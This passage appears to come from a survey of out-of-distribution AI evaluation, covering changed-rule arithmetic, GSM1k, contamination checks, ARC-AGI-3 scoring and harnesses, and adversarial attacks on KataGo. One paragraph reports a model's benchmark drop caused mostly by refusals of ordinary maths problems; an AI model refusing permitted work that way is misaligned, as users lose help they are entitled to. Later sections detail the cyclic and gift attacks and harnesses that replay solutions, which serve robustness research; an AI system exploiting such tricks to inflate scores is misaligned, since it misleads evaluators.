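Models also fall back on base 10 in more recent work. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints several replies to a question about 66 + 50 in base 7. One gives 116, the base-10 sum, while others correctly give 146.

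*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) combines a changed rule with longer numbers. It compares base 7 with base 10 for addition and multiplication of numbers with 1 to 10 digits, using 50 problems for each combination and 32 attempts at each problem. The resulting 1,600 answers per model and combination are not independent tests, because repeated attempts mostly show how consistent a model is on the same problem. One-digit addition in base 7 has fewer than 50 different problems, since two digits from 1 to 6 make only 36 ordered pairs.

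### Newly written and newly collected data

Templates can only produce questions that resemble their originals. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) instead had people write new questions in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. They began with 2,108 problems. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any with differing answers, which left 1,419. After a further review and a step to match the size of the answers to GSM8K's, 1,205 problems remained, which the researchers called GSM1k.

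"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" tested whether its new GSM1k questions were comparable to those in GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K questions and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new questions were, if anything, slightly easier.

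The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8%. Nearly all Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new questions, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models that had apparently overfitted to GSM8K could solve new problems. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of GSM1k. Because tests with people had shown that the new questions were no harder, this result is easier to interpret than the drop on GSM-Symbolic. It supports the modest conclusion that some GSM8K scores were a few points too high.

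Researchers test image classifiers on newly collected data. To build ImageNet-V2, they followed the original ImageNet test set's collection process as closely as they could. Other tests use animal photos from cameras in new places, or tissue samples from a hospital not in the training data. Such data resemble real use more closely than artificially altered images do, but the evaluator can't tell exactly what has changed. If a classifier fails on samples from a new hospital, the cause could be a difference in the stain, the scanner or the patients.

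### Newer models and olympiad problems

Small changes to grade-school maths problems no longer affect the strongest models much. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strengths, to the same 100 problems that GSM-Symbolic used. Only the performance of GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, collapsed when the questions contained distracting material. *GSM-SEM* (2026) also changed the meaning of the questions. Across 14 model set-ups, performance fell most when it combined these changes with others, such as new names and numbers.

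*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) used harder material, applying 13 changes of format and presentation to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy dropped by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while some open models fell to 0% on certain changes. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by an average of 52%, which the researchers attributed mostly to refusals. An evaluator who counted refusals as wrong answers without saying so would have made this look like a failure of reasoning.

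*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports larger drops on single problems. The paper plans a competition based on problems from the AI Mathematical Olympiad and other contests. Entrants will try to predict, partly from a model's activations, whether it can still solve a problem after such changes. Mathematicians make the variants by writing a program for each problem that computes the answer from its numbers.

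One template concerns a triangle ABC with variable side lengths that satisfy CA > BC > 2AB. The bisector of angle B meets AC at X. A circle passes through A, B and X, and Y is another point on the circle with CY = CX. The line XY meets BC at E. The length BE is a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and the answer is m + n. The outline below works through the template's steps for one choice of sides.

| Step | Formula | Result for BC = 10, CA = 12, AB = 4 |
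|---|---|---|
| Find the length CX | BC · CA / (BC + AB) | 60/7 |
| Find the power of C (how far C lies outside the circle, as a product of lengths) | CX · CA | 720/7 |
| Find B′, where the circle meets line BC again | CB′ = power / BC | 72/7 |
| Find the length CE | (BC · CB′ + CX²) / (BC + CB′) | 4,320/497 |
| Subtract to get BE | BC − CE | 650/497 |
| Add m and n | 650 + 497 | 1,147 |

The published program gives wrong answers for some permitted side lengths because it converts BE from a decimal to a fraction by trying denominators only up to 999. For sides of 9, 10 and 4, the exact value of BE is 5,589/2,821, so the answer should be 8,410. The program instead uses the nearby fraction 949/479 and returns 1,428, so a model that solved the problem correctly would be marked wrong. The stated conditions also allow side lengths that cannot form a triangle. A generator can screen out both kinds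 of case once somebody has noticed them.

In an appendix, Štefánik and colleagues list these examples of accuracy before and after a change.

| Problem | Model | Change | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bbd91e | Qwen3.5 | Made unsolvable by an expert | 100% | 10% |
| a1d40b | Qwen3-8B | Made unsolvable by an expert | 100% | 10% |
| 71beb6 | GPT-OSS-120B | Expert edit, same answer | 70% | 20% |
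| 057f8a | Qwen3.5 | Irrelevant information | 60% | 20% |
| 057f8a | Qwen3.5 | New subject matter, same mathematics | 60% | 10% |
| 057f8a | Qwen3.5 | New names | 60% | 20% |
| 480182 | GPT-5.2 | Rewording | 100% | 60% |
| 057f8a | Qwen3.5 | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| 349493 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |

Each row describes one model on one problem, chosen to illustrate a drop, so the table cannot show how common such drops are. It also omits the number of runs. If each percentage came from ten runs, a fall from 60% to 30% could easily be chance (p is about 0.37), but a fall from 100% to 10% could not. The two largest drops, unlike the rest, measure whether the model recognised that the problem had no solution. The triangle problem above is number 480182, but GPT-5.2's drop on it came from rewording, so the fault in the program wouldn't have affected that drop.

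### When the training data are secret

An evaluator can't confirm that a variant is new to a leading model without access to the model's training data. Base-9 arithmetic certainly appears online, and many of the other changed rules that Wu and colleagues used probably do too. They point out that the gap might be larger under conditions that were absent from training. An outside evaluator can only infer that a test is out-of-distribution, usually from one of four kinds of evidence.

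The simplest method is to use a test published after the model's developers stopped collecting data, because the model cannot have learned from it. Zhang and colleagues used this reasoning to check GSM1k. They ran GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on data from before GSM8K appeared in 2021, and found little difference between the models' results on the two collections. For newer models, the stated cut-off may apply only to the main body of training text, not to material the developer added later. A problem with a recent date may also be an old one that was reposted.

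Private test sets avoid this uncertainty while they stay private. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k unpublished, but to test closed models they had to send the questions to the companies that run them. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on these questions, and held back a few extra problems in case of a leak. The AIMO organisers plan to run entries on their own servers, without an internet connection, against 30 unpublished problems. This isn't possible with a model that runs only on its developer's machines. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking the questions for mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025. Once a test is published, later models can be trained on it. GSM-Symbolic's templates and generated questions are public, so a high score on it today is weaker evidence than the same score in 2024.

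Developers can check for overlap by searching the training data for test items. They commonly remove documents that share long runs of words with a benchmark, and some compare numerical representations of meaning to find near copies. Searching for shared words misses translations and paraphrases, while comparing meanings requires a similarity cut-off, and a strict one will also discard ordinary questions on the same subject. Outsiders can't run either kind of search without access to the training data.

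Memorisation tests need only the model. One method measures the probability the model assigns to the exact text of the test questions, which should be higher for text it has already seen. Zhang and colleagues found that models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops in accuracy on GSM1k. The rank correlation was about 0.6, which suggests that memorisation explains part of the drop, but other causes could explain much of it. The evidence is weaker still for a single model. Test questions written in a stock style may get a high probability even if the model never saw them, and a model that learned from a paraphrase may assign a low probability to the original wording. Many closed models don't reveal these probabilities, so the method can't be used on them.

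Contamination doesn't prove that a model can't solve new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve new problems even if its training data included some of the test.

### When old and new scores rise together

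Accuracy on the original test can still predict accuracy on new data, even when the new accuracy is lower. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and compared their accuracy on data like the training data with their accuracy on shifted data. They plotted the results on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%, so that the distance from 50% to 84% is the same as from 84% to 97.7%. For many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. Among 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the line explained 99.6% of the variation.

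The line usually lay below equal accuracy, meaning that nearly every model did worse on the shifted data than on familiar data. But the models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Once an evaluator has drawn the line for a particular shift, a new model's position relative to it helps explain the model's drop in accuracy. A model on the line has the same weakness as other models with similar scores, while a model far below it has a problem of its own.

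The line is less useful for choosing between models with nearly equal scores, such as D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50, because a trend that holds across accuracies from 50% to 90% may not hold for such small differences.

For some shifts, there is no clear linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues found none when they tested tumour classifiers on tissue from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new samples. Adding a common kind of random noise to images also weakened the correlation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the relationship can even reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data. This can happen if some training examples are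 wrongly labelled and the inputs have many features that are irrelevant to the task. Intuitively, a model can use irrelevant features to memorise the wrongly labelled examples, and those features then cause errors when the data change.

Both patterns appear in the tests with changed rules. Wu and colleagues found that on most of these tests, the models that scored best under the usual rules also did best under the new ones. But GPT-4 and PaLM-2, an older Google model, reversed order on a task that involved turning compass directions into coordinates. With the usual directions and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 98% and PaLM-2 scored 84%. When the researchers turned the compass by 180 degrees, GPT-4 fell to 9% and PaLM-2 rose to 91%.

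## Tests made of new tasks: the ARC-AGI series

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test a system on new tasks rather than on variants of tasks it already does well. They consist of puzzles and games whose rules their designers made up for the test, so a system has to work out each rule during the test. Chollet built the first benchmark in 2019 to go with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, now runs the series.

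The newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026, when no leading model scored above 1%. By September the best score was 62.7%, or 99.9% when the same model ran with different software around it. The rise may mean that models have become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks, that their developers trained them on similar games, or both. The gap between the two September scores shows that a result can also depend heavily on how the evaluator runs the test.

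### Grid puzzles

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours.

Suppose the first pair shows three blue shapes, and the one that is both largest and furthest left turns red. The rule could be about size or position. In the second pair, the largest shape is on the right and again turns red, which rules out position. The solver should therefore colour the largest shape in the new grid red. Solving this invented puzzle requires recognising objects and comparing their sizes, but no vocabulary or factual knowledge.

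*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the third benchmark, reports that people need on average about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which often involves applying several rules in sequence. The foundation tested ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 untrained people and describes it as 100% solvable. According to an online post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, this means that at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved all or part of it, but nobody is known to have solved the whole set.

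In a 2020 contest, the winning program solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger helped little. Large gains came only with models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer.

ARC-AGI-2 was much harder for these models. In April 2025, o3 scored about 3%. A smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, returned answers to only 11 of 120 puzzles at its highest setting and got two right. ARC Prize asked people not to report this as 18%, because it expected the figure to fall once the model attempted harder puzzles. If the missing answers count as wrong, the score is under 2%.

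Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly. By late 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

### Hidden puzzles that are no longer new

Official scores on both benchmarks come from private puzzles, so a developer can't train on the answers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer can still prepare a model for them. The developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles in the same style, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this loop can produce millions of puzzles. A private puzzle may then be very similar to many training examples, even though it isn't among them, so the model needs little adaptation to solve it, as with Chollet's table of densely packed examples.

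Contest entrants openly use generated puzzles. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 contest, scoring 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model, synthetic data and further training during the test. The foundation believes the training of leading commercial models has had a similar effect, whether or not their developers intended it.

Its published evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of digits. The prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which colour each digit stood for, but the model's reasoning correctly named the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to 3 and 6: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

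This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC-AGI material. It doesn't show that Gemini had seen the private puzzles, because it could have learned the colour code from public material. It also doesn't show how much this familiarity raised Gemini's score. To measure that, an evaluator would need puzzles of similar difficulty in a format that wasn't in its training data.

The foundation concluded that private tasks must now be out-of-distribution relative to any public examples. For ARC-AGI-3, it changed the format and deliberately made the private games different from the public ones.

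### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 small games. Each one shows a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and waits for the player to act. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. The player receives no explanation of the controls, the rules or what counts as winning. The prompt for AI models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and then explains only how to submit a move.

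One public game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but a new player sees only coloured cells. The player has to try the keys, notice which shapes respond, work out which ones are dangerous and infer the goal. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

To check that two games were different enough, the designers compared programs that solve them. If solving each game separately takes 100 lines of code, but a single program of 100 lines or fewer can solve both, the games probably have too much in common. The designers also tried to avoid games that resemble existing video games. Neither check compares the games with a particular model's training data, which the foundation can't see.

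Automated players then made up to a million random moves in each game to catch levels that luck alone could solve. The designers wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they were more lenient with first levels. In the game ls20, random play solves the first level once in 355 attempts. The winning entry in a 2025 preview contest had scored 12.58% by searching for a winning sequence of actions, guided by a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the picture.

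The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games, which it calls semi-private, to test commercial models and reserves the other 55 for its contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them. One contest entrant told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

As with GSM1k, testing a commercial model means sending the private items to its developer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation at first declined to run verified tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on retaining the data.

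The foundation tested every game on people before accepting it. In 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco, 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt.

The ARC Prize Foundation calls ARC-AGI-3 100% solvable by humans, but most human attempts failed. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

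### Scoring by the number of actions

A system's score depends on which levels it completes and how many actions it uses. For each level, the foundation sets a human baseline, *h*, which is the median number of actions used by the people who completed it. If the system uses *a* actions, its score for the level is (*h*/*a*)².

With a baseline of 10 actions, a system that uses 10 scores 100%, one that uses 20 scores 25%, and one that uses 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to actions used heavily penalises trial and error. In official tests, the foundation saves money by stopping a model when it reaches five times the baseline, so the system that needs 100 actions would score zero, and the lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

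Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first four levels of a six-level game, needs twice as many actions on the fifth and fails the sixth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25)/21, or about 54%, even though it completed five of the six levels.

ARC Prize changed the scoring rule on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline had been the second-best player's result. But in at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could put the shortest route out of reach. A lucky player could then set a baseline that skill alone wouldn't meet, so ARC Prize switched to the median result. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that an excellent result on one level can offset a slightly weak one on another. Together, the changes raised scores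 by about half a percentage point.

The text of the revised paper gives the new maximum as 115%, but the formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows about 132%. The difference affects only how much one level can compensate for another, because a separate limit caps the score for a whole game at 100%.

On difficult levels, the baseline can depend on very few people. Only two players finished bp35, so the baseline for its last level is the slower player's count. (With an even number of players, the foundation takes the slower of the two in the middle.)

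### The software around the model

The best official score on the semi-private games rose from 0.5% in March 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) to 30.2% in July (Claude Opus 5) and 62.7% in September (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Astra ran at its maximum reasoning effort, but the foundation had time to test Opus 5 only at High. Astra scored 54.8% at High, though the two companies' settings may not be equivalent.

These scores come from a deliberately simple harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and context during a test. Other harnesses have produced very different results.

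| Model | Games | ARC Prize's simple harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A variant of tr87 | 0% | 97.1% (Duke University) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | bp35 | 0% | 0% (Duke University) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% (OpenAI's settings) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55 semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% (OpenAI's context management) |

The Duke harness lets a model write Python code to search and process the record of its own moves. Researchers developed this harness and others around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and the foundation then tried them on the full public set. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites the first two rows of the table as evidence that a harness's success on games its builders have seen does not carry over to games they haven't seen.

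But tr87 is not one of those three games, so the 97.1% looks like successful transfer to a new game, and the 0% on bp35 looks like a failure to transfer. People also found bp35 harder than tr87, which half of those who tried it finished. The two results show that Opus 4.6 could read the frames well enough to play, so something else caused its zero on tr87 without the harness.

The foundation's stronger argument for leaving custom harnesses out of its official scores is that a harness can contain the solutions. To demonstrate this, it released one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Knowledge of the games can also pass from one model to another. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent based on GPT-5.6 that scored 100% on the public games. A second model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then scored 96.4% using manuals the first had written. The foundation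 wants its official scores to measure the model's own generality, not human preparation for the benchmark.

OpenAI objected that the simple harness understated what its models could do. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. At one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold only about 40 frames, while a single level of vc33 takes about 50 actions.

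OpenAI turned on one setting that preserves private reasoning between moves and another, called compaction, that summarises older history instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because it trains its models to work with them and uses them in its products. Neither setting contains any information about the games, so prior knowledge of the games can't easily explain the difference between the runs.

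OpenAI estimated from the published human logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A score of 100%, called the human baseline, is therefore far above average human performance. The baseline for each level includes only people who completed it, while the average also includes those who gave up or got stuck.

Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's case. The technology news site The Decoder reports that he still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark, but allowed general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that letting companies use different settings could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

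The foundation now publishes two results, one from each of two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, where each model must decide what to write in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness tests a model with the context-management features its developer designed for it, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

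With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. The 96.7% run had reasoning effort set to "none" and cost less than the 62.7% run. Keeping track of earlier moves therefore seems to have mattered more than thinking longer about each one. If "none" means that the model produced no private reasoning, retaining that reasoning can't explain the improvement at that setting, and compaction may have mattered more.

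The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with Opus 5. However, the 99.9% score is more informative about whether Astra can learn these games when it has a working memory, because the games were still hidden and the harness contained no strategies for them.

### What Astra did in the games

Astra often represented a game in compact symbols. In s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, one of its notes read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, and the note lists three planned changes in order. Other notes recorded which cell operated each control, or the player's position and direction.

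ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In the game tu93, Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added programs for combat and moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. ARC Prize treats such runs as results for the model and its tools together.

These records suggest that Astra built a model of each game's rules and corrected that model as it played. But s5i5 and tu93 are public games, so Astra could have seen descriptions of them in training. The private games provide better evidence that Astra can adapt, because it could not solve them with stored solutions to public games.

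With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules, which blind trial and error can't explain. Before launch, it had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve.

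The action count excludes internal reasoning and tool use, so a system can consider thousands of possibilities before making one move. A run with few actions can therefore still be expensive. Astra's run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game. Human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

The count also leaves out practice before the test, which Chollet's definition takes into account. If Astra had trained on thousands of similar games, it might recognise a mechanic after one or two moves, while a less practised system would need twenty.

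The foundation said at launch that a perfect score would not prove artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it doesn't claim that Astra has achieved AGI. It points out that the games, unlike many real tasks, have fixed, predictable rules and definite goals.

### Signs of training for the format

Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that the company could have trained the model on similar games without seeing the private ones. Such training might reward useful habits such as trying every control, looking for hidden rules and recovering from mistakes. Anthropic has not explained the model's jump in score.

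One way to look for such training is to try the model on interactive games from another source. Guanghan Ning keeps a private benchmark of this kind, called Witness. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically level with Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, an open model. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3.

In one of the Witness games, which used common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have relied on prior knowledge or clues in the opening picture. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data specific to the genre, although his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used.

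Greg Kamradt, one of ARC-AGI-3's creators, replied that the first game might not test novelty and that the second could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite a much lower overall score. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness more broadly, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

The two improvements are hard to compare in size, partly because ARC-AGI-3 squares its efficiency ratio. A model that goes from taking four times as many actions as the human baseline to 1.25 times as many raises its score on a level from about 6% to 64%. The same improvement in play could produce a much smaller gain on a benchmark with a different scoring rule. One poor result on an unusual game is also too little evidence of a general weakness. The Witness results are compatible with targeted training but don't establish it.

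Even if Anthropic did train for the format, the resulting skill might not be narrow. Ning compared the situation to coding, where developers first focused on a few popular benchmarks, then trained on a wider and wider range of problems until models became useful programmers. Practice at exploring unfamiliar games could likewise help with other unfamiliar tasks. Kamradt said that judging how broad the gains are would require detailed results on more unfamiliar tasks. Comparing successive models on the same set of tasks would then show whether they improve only on games that resemble ARC-AGI-3.

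Another approach is to hide the format as well as the test items. In *Mystery Game Puzzles*, from the research institute Epoch AI, models must find the best move in each of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI does not name the game, so that developers can't easily prepare for it, but this also prevents outsiders from judging how unfamiliar the variant is.

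## Searching for inputs that break the system

In the tests described so far, evaluators chose the items without looking at the system's answers. In an adversarial search, the evaluator uses each answer to decide what to try next. Sampling estimates how often a system fails on some distribution, while a search looks for the worst case, however rare. Runs of 9s quickly expose the rule-of-thumb adder, for example, but they don't show how often it fails in ordinary use.

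### How to run a fair search

As with variants, the evaluator first states what may change and what must stay the same. For a maths question, the rule might allow one extra sentence that doesn't change the answer. In a game, any legal move is allowed. Without such a rule, a search can appear to break the system by turning a clear question into an ambiguous one.

The evaluator also sets the search's access and budget. A search may use only the system's answers, or also the probabilities behind them, or the network's weights. The budget is a number of queries or an amount of computing time. Access and budget both belong in the report of the result, because a search with more access and a larger budget finds more inputs that break the system.

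The next step is to compare the search with random changes of the same number and size. If a directed search makes the system fail on 30% of the questions and random edits make it fail on 28%, the system is fragile, but the search has added almost nothing. People should then check that the evaluator's answers are still correct for the edited questions the system failed.

Trying these inputs on other systems helps locate the cause. If the same inputs break systems built by different teams, the fault may lie in a shared training method. After a developer repairs the fault, the evaluator has to search the repaired system for new inputs that break it, because rerunning the old ones only tests whether the old attack still works.

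### Training an opponent for KataGo

Researchers have carried out nearly all of these steps on programs that play Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then looks ahead from the most promising moves. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of future positions the program considers before each move.

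In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use its weights.

The adversary's network started with random weights, played against KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A program that trains against itself predicts its opponent's moves as if they were its own, so it is unlikely to explore moves that work only against a different program's mistakes. The first opponents were early, weaker versions of KataGo, because a network that loses every game learns slowly. Each time the adversary won often enough, the researchers switched to a later version or gave KataGo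 more visits.

The first adversary exploited a loophole in the scoring. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. But the repaired program still had a weakness that the old attack did not reveal. The researchers trained a new adversary against it, which won all 1,048 games when the repaired program played without search.

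The new adversary didn't depend on the repair, since it also beat the original KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last row covers only 50 games, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even so, extra search clearly reduced the problem, but did not remove it. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

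### The ring

The adversary starts by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. For much of this time KataGo could save the ring with a simple move, but its network typically puts its chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before the capture. KataGo then loses the ring and the game. The researchers call this a cyclic attack.

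The adversary beats KataGo despite being a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary, and it ranked as a novice on a public server after more than 2,300 games.

The researchers also tested whether any odd play was enough to beat KataGo. Random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of games against the original KataGo when it played black without search. None of these simple attacks worked well once KataGo had four visits. An earlier version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game even to completely random moves. The comparison with random play matters because a trained adversary's wins against that version would have been little evidence of how well the search for attacks worked.

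One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help against a KataGo bot that was the strongest on the server. The same player won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Beating KataGo with conventional play is much harder. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one with a head start of two stones. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of winning consistently on those terms. The two players faced different versions of KataGo with different settings, so their results aren't directly comparable.

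Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. These rates are low partly because the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies. People who understood the strategy adapted it and beat both programs and several others, so the automatic transfer test understated how many programs shared the weakness.

Wang and colleagues also looked at KataGo's activations. They made pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, with the ring closed in one and broken in the other but the state of the game almost the same. The activations were fairly similar through layer 25 of the network, but in layer 26 a few channels (sets of activations with one value for each point on the board) differed sharply. The same channels also changed in a later version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions. As a control,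 the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels showed no unusual difference.

This links the channels to rings but doesn't show that the channels cause the bad moves, because the researchers didn't alter the channels and watch what KataGo then played. They also noticed that ring-trained versions began to diverge several layers earlier, so the fault may start before layer 26.

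### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. This stopped the existing adversary almost completely, but after further training the adversary won 47% of 400 games against a repaired version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One was this same method after more than a year of training, by which time the developer had added more positions and raised their share to a few tenths of a percent.

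Another was an arms race of nine rounds, in which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were against itself.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network might evaluate small groups correctly by a local method that fails on large ones. For the remaining defence, the researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players.

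They trained new adversaries against each defence. The table includes one figure, 27%, from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary of the work.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
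| Nine-round arms race | Ring, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. The attack exploits a new weakness, but works less well when KataGo searches more.

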